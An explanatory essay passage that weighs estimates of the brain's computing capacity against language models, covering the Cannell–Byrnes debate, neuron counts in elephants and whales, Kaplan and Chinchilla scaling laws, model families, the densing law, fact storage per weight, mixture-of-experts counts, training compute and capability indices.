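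Cannell did not think that the brain's small store of information helps much, because compact storage and fast computation conflict. For example, a small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene, but finding the colour of a single point requires using all its weights. A large table of points takes up more memory but needs only a few look-ups. He compared language models to the small network and the brain to the table. He thought that language models and the brain's language areas compute largely the same thing, but that the brain's larger, sparser version needs less energy and far less training data.

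### Whether software has to copy the circuit

Byrnes replied that Cannell's numbers apply to a program that copies the brain's circuit, and that nobody has to write such a program. A synapse both stores information and calculates with it. If the brain needs one fact in 1,000 different calculations, it may need 1,000 synapses, while a computer can store the fact once and look it up each time. The cortex also contains columns of about 100 closely linked neurons, and he suspected that a programmer could replace each column with a few lines of code.

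He also tested the claim that the brain's design saves computation. If the whole cortex performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, the tenth of it that handles language and concepts performs 3 × 10¹² in the 0.3 seconds that one thought might take. He estimated that a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10¹¹ operations, a tenth as many. Cannell put the pass at about 8 × 10¹¹ and thought that the brain might perform only 10¹³ operations per second, which would make the brain slightly more efficient. Both sides of the comparison involve so much guesswork that the result is roughly a tie. It doesn't support the idea that the brain's extra synapses save much arithmetic, but they could still help it learn from less data.

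| | Operations per second | Memory | RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Not in this range | 0.1 to 1,200, counting only arithmetic |
| Byrnes | At most 10¹⁴ | At most 10 GB, later 100 GB | Probably 1 |
| Cannell | 10¹⁴, or 10¹⁷ with full tables | 100 TB at one byte per synapse | About 100, counting only bandwidth |

Cannell's and Byrnes's estimates of the arithmetic both fall within Carlsmith's range, and they agree on the number of pulses. Cannell is right about what it would take to copy the brain's circuit, but Byrnes is right that an AI does not need a copy. It is still unclear whether a compact program can also learn as well as a brain. Cannell estimates that GPT-3 trained on almost a thousand times as much language as a person takes in. Byrnes wrote in 2024 that spare capacity probably helps a brain learn by letting it keep track of a huge number of unlikely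 ideas in case one turns out to be true, though he thought this matters for less than 1 percent of the brain's activity.

Experiments could help settle the matter. Researchers could train networks of very different sizes on only as much language as a child hears. If a network that fits on one card learned about as much as the child, brain-sized networks would look unnecessary, but if only enormous sparse networks came close, Cannell's case would be much stronger. Researchers could also train a large network, compress it to fit on a card, and test how well it learns something new. If the compressed network kept its knowledge but learned badly, that would suggest the extra connections had helped it learn. Recordings from the cortex could show whether its columns act as single units.

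Models with a trillion weights do difficult intellectual work with far fewer connections than a brain has, which so far supports Byrnes on that point. But they do not fit on one gaming card, and they were trained on far more text than any person could read.

### Elephants and other animals

Comparing animals avoids the problem of converting synapses into weights, because all brains consist of neurons. The African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, so it would be far more intelligent than a human if the total number of neurons determined intelligence. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues got this figure by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in small samples.

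About 251 billion of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum. Its cortex weighs twice as much as a human's but has only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in a human's. The elephant is good evidence against using total neuron counts. It is a particular problem for estimates like Dettmers's, which attributes almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum and so implies that an elephant should greatly outperform a person.

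The elephant brain is weaker evidence against counting synapses than against counting neurons. If the elephant's granule cells receive about four inputs each, as human granule cells do, the 250 billion of them account for only a trillion synapses, about 1 percent of the number in a human brain. There is no reliable synapse count for the whole elephant brain, so humans may have more synapses despite having fewer neurons.

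The comparison with elephants also doesn't settle whether the number of neurons in the cortex matters. Humans have about three times as many cortical neurons as elephants, as we would expect if the number did matter. But a 2014 study estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion, more than twice as many as a human. The study used a different counting method, which can change the totals, but probably not enough to bring the whale's count down to the human one. Cortical neurons also differ between species in their size, spacing and number of synapses, so even a perfect count would not show how much computing each cortex does.

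Comparisons between animals and machines are even harder, because the two often do different things. A honey bee has roughly a billion synapses, according to Byrnes, while a chess program with fewer than 50 million weights can beat any human player. The bee has at least 20 times as many connections, but it uses them to fly, navigate and find flowers.

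## Whether more connections make a network more capable

Comparing a chess program with a bee reveals little about the value of size, because they do such different things. Developers have given the same exams to hundreds of language models, from very small to very large, so these models are a better test. The results bear on the last premise of the brain argument, that a network with enough connections, trained with known methods, will be about as capable as a person.

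### The first scaling law

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. If a model always narrowed the next token down to seven equally likely options, one of them correct, its loss would be ln(7), or about 1.95.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion weights. With enough text and training, the loss depended on the number of weights N in a remarkably regular way:

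loss = (88 trillion / N)^0.076

Each doubling of the number of weights, N, multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076 = 0.95, a reduction of 5 percent. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many weights. The figure of 88 trillion depends on how the program splits text into tokens, so its closeness to the number of synapses in a human brain is a coincidence.

The arrangement of the weights mattered much less than their number. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This is good evidence for judging a network by its number of connections, at least among networks of the same basic design.

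Kaplan and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger network and more text. They found that larger networks learned more from each token, so they recommended spending most of any extra computing on size. By their estimate, a developer with ten times as much computing should make the network 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights but trained on only 300 billion tokens.

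### A smaller network that did better

Two years later, researchers at DeepMind concluded that these large models had been trained on far too little text. Training usually changes the weights less and less as it nears its planned end. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule of changes for every model, so it took its losses for shorter training from the middle of long runs, when the changes were still large. This distorted the comparison between adding weights and adding text.

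Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights. They found that the number of weights and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, which led to the rule of about 20 tokens per weight.

DeepMind tested the rule against Gopher, its earlier model with 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens. The new model, Chinchilla, had a quarter as many weights, 70 billion, but 1.4 trillion training tokens, and took about as much computing to train. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent, Gopher 60.0 percent and the older GPT-3 43.9 percent. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only 4 of the test's 57 subjects.

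### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N weights trained on D tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since text is not completely predictable. The second term is the added loss from having a limited number of weights, and the third is the added loss from having limited text. For 7 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.183 + 0.163 = 2.04.

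This formula turned out to be inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the coloured dots in one of the 2022 paper's graphs and fitted the formula again. The published version implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per weight, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors when it should have added them up, and rounding the exponents for publication had made the fit worse. The corrected formula is

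loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

and its best ratio is about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another problem, that the 2022 paper's weight counts differ by up to 15 percent from those calculated with a standard formula. The ratio stayed at about 20 whichever counts they used.

| Weights | Training tokens | Loss, 2022 formula | Loss, corrected formula |
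|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.04 | 2.07 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 7 billion | 14 trillion | 1.96 | 2.03 |
| 100 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.90 |

For a model with 7 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the 2022 formula predicts that ten times the weights would help about as much as ten times the text. The corrected formula predicts that the extra weights would help more than twice as much as the extra text, because the model already has 200 tokens per weight.

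The network in the last row has about as many weights as a brain has synapses. It has 14,000 times as many weights as the first network, but its loss is only 0.17 lower because it doesn't have more text to learn from. But small differences in loss can matter. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss was less than 0.03 below Gopher's, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU.

A network of that size would need about 2,000 trillion tokens to reach the recommended ratio. These figures are rough because they extend the formulas far beyond the largest model they were based on, which had 16 billion weights. But they show that the premise about "enough connections" is incomplete, because a network also needs a matching amount of data.

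### Families of models

Developers often train several sizes of a model by nearly the same method, which makes the effect of size easy to see. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Alibaba released six sizes of its programming model Qwen2.5-Coder in September 2024, and every step up in size brought a higher score:

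| Weights | Index score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 87.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 102.4 |
| 3 billion | 107.2 |
| 7 billion | 112.7 |
| 14 billion | 116.1 |
| 32 billion | 119.2 |

The gains shrink as the models grow. Meta's Llama 3.1 follows the same pattern, scoring 115.4 with 8 billion weights, 125.5 with 70 billion and 129.0 with 405 billion. The scores are uncertain by several points, but they clearly rise with model size.

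The number of weights is a much weaker guide to capability when comparing models from different developers. Falcon-180B and Mistral 7B both came out in September 2023. Falcon has about 25 times as many weights, but the two scored 111.7 and 111.8.

### Better models of the same size

Later models also did far better than earlier ones of the same size. Epoch AI's comparison of models that can run on gaming cards includes GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test on which guessing would give a score of 25 percent.

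| Model | Release | Weights | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 1.8 trillion (estimate) | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 33 billion | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | January 2025 | 33 billion | 62% |
| Qwen3 32B | April 2025 | 33 billion | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen3 8B | May 2025 | 8 billion | 61% |
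| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 32 billion | 74% |
| Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 4 billion | 61% |

The score rose from 47 to 74 percent in ten months for networks with about 32 billion weights, and from 30 to 61 percent in just over a year for those with 8 billion. Hunyuan 4B scored twice as high as GPT-4 with about 1/430 of GPT-4's estimated number of weights.

GPT-4's score of 31 percent is close to what guessing would get, so the test is too hard to show what GPT-4 could do. The capabilities index is a better measure of GPT-4 because it includes easier tests, and it also covers 2026 models. Epoch AI gives the first version of GPT-4 a score of 126.2. Google's Gemma models for home use rose from 122.4 in June 2024 to 130.8 in March 2025 and 142.4 in April 2026, while their size grew only from 27 to 31 billion weights. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, the mixture of experts that often appears in home users'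 tests, scored 145.0 in April 2026, about the same as the best models of any size a year earlier. Models that fit on a gaming card were still well behind the highest score by August 2026, which was 162.5.

Some of the rise probably comes from developers tuning small models to the tests, as Epoch AI warns. Tuning is unlikely to explain most of it, because the index draws on many tests, and because models from several companies improved together.

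### What changed when the size did not

One change was the amount of training text. The rule of 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training computation, but it doesn't count the computation needed to run the model afterwards. A developer who expects heavy use can train a smaller model on more text. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 2,000 per weight. By the corrected formula, this gives the same loss as a model with 33 billion weights trained on 20 tokens per weight. Training the smaller model takes about five times as much computation, but running it takes only a quarter of the memory.

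The quality of the training text matters too. Microsoft trained Phi-4, which has 15 billion weights, largely on explanations and exercises generated by other models. Phi-4 scored 57.5 percent on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, ten points more than Qwen2.5 32B had three months earlier.

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion weights, generated solutions to many problems, and the company trained smaller models to reproduce them token by token. This accounts for the rise from 47 to 62 percent at 33 billion weights. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere then got 59.6 percent by training Qwen2.5 32B on only 1,000 worked solutions. These examples must mostly have taught the model to use what its weights already held, since so few cannot have taught it much science.

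Distillation weakens the case against size somewhat. The small model needs fewer connections partly because a much larger network had already found the solutions.

These models also learned from the worked solutions to reason before answering. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, reads them back as it continues, and often detects mistakes. Every token requires another pass through the network, so a long solution can contain many more consecutive steps than the network has layers.

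The clearest evidence that capability depends on more than the number of weights comes from pairs of models with the same number. DeepSeek built R1 from its earlier model V3, mainly by rewarding correct answers to problems. In Epoch AI's data, V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 and R1 scored 139.7 a month later. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of a model with 235 billion weights. The version that reasons before answering scored 144.8, and the other scored 139.0. Both differences are larger than the 3.5 points Llama 3.1 gained from nearly six times as many weights.

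Reasoning lets a network do more with the same weights by using each one many times. Qwen3 32B was measured at 61 tokens a second on an RTX 5090. At that speed, it writes a 10,000-token solution in under three minutes and uses every weight 10,000 times. AlexNet's filters also reuse weights, but across different places in a picture rather than over time. Users can also run a model several times on one problem and take the most common answer.

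Longer reasoning or a larger model can make each answer more expensive. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) collected the cost of running benchmarks on models from April 2024 to November 2025. They measured how fast scores rose over time, both overall and at a fixed cost per test. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose only about half as fast at a fixed cost, and the rest of the improvement accompanied higher spending. Spending mattered much less for tests of mathematics and programming.

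### The densing law

A group mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing tried to measure how much ability developers get from each weight. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined a model's capability density as

density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of weights a reference model would need to do equally well. If a model with 3 billion weights scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 12 divided by 3, or 4.

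Nobody had trained reference models of every size, so the group estimated how they would perform. They trained six small models, with 5 million to 800 million weights, and fitted a formula for how the loss depends on model size and the amount of training text. They then used larger open models to relate loss to test scores. With these two relationships, they could convert a model's test score to a loss, and that loss to an effective size.

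Across 29 open models and five benchmarks, the highest density (capability relative to the number of weights) doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion weights, matched Mistral 7B, with about 7 billion, four months after Mistral's release. Researchers at Tsinghua University attribute the trend to better network designs, training algorithms and data processing.

At constant precision, the number of connections that fit in the memory of top gaming cards doubles every 3.3 years. Density grew about 12 times as fast. If both trends continued, the effective size of the best model on a card would double about every three months, almost entirely because of better models.

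The trend cannot continue for long. If it did, a model with about 2 million weights would match Mistral 7B by December 2026. Such a model could store at most about a megabyte of information, far too little for a general-knowledge test like MMLU.

Progress also appears slower when measured by cost. Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms reduced the cost of reaching a given score about threefold a year, compared with about twelvefold for the densing law. Their figure includes the cost of long reasoning. Density counts only weights, so a model that scores higher because it writes ten times as much has a higher density but isn't cheaper to use.

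Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compares progress with Moore's law more directly. The best model that could run on a MacBook Pro went from 10 to 47 points on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis in 24 months, which the article describes as a doubling every 10.7 months. That comparison means little, because scoring 47 on a set of tests does not mean a model has 4.7 times the ability of one that scores 10.

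### Facts take up weights

Density has improved for reasoning but apparently not for memory. A model can learn a better method of solving equations without more weights, but it has to store the year in which an obscure museum opened because it cannot work that out.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented facts and found that each weight can store about 2 bits. Morris and colleagues (2025) found about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-style models. Storing a founding year from the last 500 years takes log₂(500), or about 9 bits, which is roughly three to five weights. At these rates, a model with 32 billion weights could store 8 to 14 GB of facts. Byrnes guessed 10 GB for the whole human cortex.

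In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a different Li, who works at the company Pine AI, tested whether newer models store facts more efficiently. Li wrote 1,400 questions, ranging from well-known facts to the research fields of rarely cited computer scientists, and gave them to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights, which explained 91 percent of the differences between models. Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size.

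The method favours this result somewhat, because Li dropped any question that a weaker model in a chosen series answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. The remaining questions were therefore bound to fit a ranking by size fairly well. But SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual knowledge, gave a similar result for the ten models with published scores. The table shows how the tests compare.

| Test | Differences in score explained by number of weights | Yearly gain at constant size |
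|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | 91% | about 1 point |
| SimpleQA | 90% | less than 1 point |
| MMLU | 71% | 7 points |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 69% | 10 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% | 24 points |

The number of weights is therefore a good guide to how many facts a model stores, but not to how well it reasons. Stored facts matter less if the model can search the web, but they still help when a little-known result is relevant and the model would not otherwise search for it.

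### Total and active weights

In a mixture of experts, the answer also depends on whether one counts all the weights or only the active ones. Li found that total weights explained 67 percent of the differences in factual knowledge between such models, while active weights explained 41 percent. This makes sense because the model can use a fact as long as the router picks the expert that holds it.

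For reasoning, a mixture of experts seems to fall between its two sizes. Alibaba released three Qwen3 models together in April 2025, and Epoch AI lists their GPQA Diamond scores with reasoning:

| Model | Total weights | Active weights | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 33 billion | 33 billion | 66.8% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 31 billion | 3 billion | 62% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15 billion | 15 billion | 60% |

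The mixture of experts did slightly better than a dense model with five times as many active weights, but worse than a dense model with about the same total number of weights, so neither count alone accurately measures its capability.

Total weights and active weights can rank large models in opposite orders. Kimi K2 has 1 trillion weights in total, 2.5 times as many as Llama 3.1's 405 billion. But Kimi uses only 32 billion per token, so Llama has almost 13 times as many active weights. Kimi scored 140.6 on the capabilities index and Llama 129.0, but Kimi is also a year newer.

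Epoch AI gives another reason not to compare the totals directly. A mixture of experts can have a huge number of weights while its developer uses far less computation to train each one. If a router sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, an average expert learns from only a sixteenth of the text.

### Training compute

Many researchers prefer to compare networks by training compute, the total number of operations used to train them. For a language model, this is about 6 × active weights × training tokens. Training compute therefore reflects the amount of training data, which a count of connections leaves out. Epoch AI considers both training compute and dataset size arguably more important than the number of weights.

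Jacob Cannell also prefers this measure, because it applies to brains as well. He multiplies a brain's operations per second by the time it spends learning, which gives about 10²⁵ operations for a person and 10¹⁷ for a honey bee. Pilot whales have more cortical neurons than people, and Cannell argues that they are not more intelligent partly because they mature sooner and have less to learn from in the open ocean. He treats training compute as a limit on ability, and a network can fall well short of it if its design is poor or its size does not suit its data.

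Gopher and Chinchilla illustrate the second problem, since they used about the same training compute but scored very differently. Better methods also change how much ability a given amount of compute provides. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from a slightly different version of its index.

| Model | Release | Total weights | Training operations | Index score |
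|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion (estimate) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Undisclosed | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 billion | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Undisclosed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 671 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

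GPT-4 took five times as much computing to train as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored 20 points lower. GPT-4 also took about twice Cannell's figure for a person, although it was far from matching a person. Grok 4 may have taken over 100 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2, but it scored only one point higher. Training compute and the number of weights both work best for comparing models from about the same time.

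### Capability indices

A capability index avoids these problems by measuring what models can do. For example, Epoch AI found that the best index scores rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived and have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

The result depends on which tests go into the index, and developers can train for those tests. The size of a point is also partly a matter of convention, so a gain from 110 to 120 may not represent as much progress as one from 150 to 160. The margin of error is wide even for a well-studied model such as GPT-4, whose 90 percent interval runs from about 121 to 130, which covers most of the gain from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3.

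An index is also of limited use for the brain argument. Before training a network, developers know how many weights it will have but not what it will score on the index. People can take many of the same tests, but their results depend on schooling and practice as well as on their brains, so a brain has no single score to compare with a network's.
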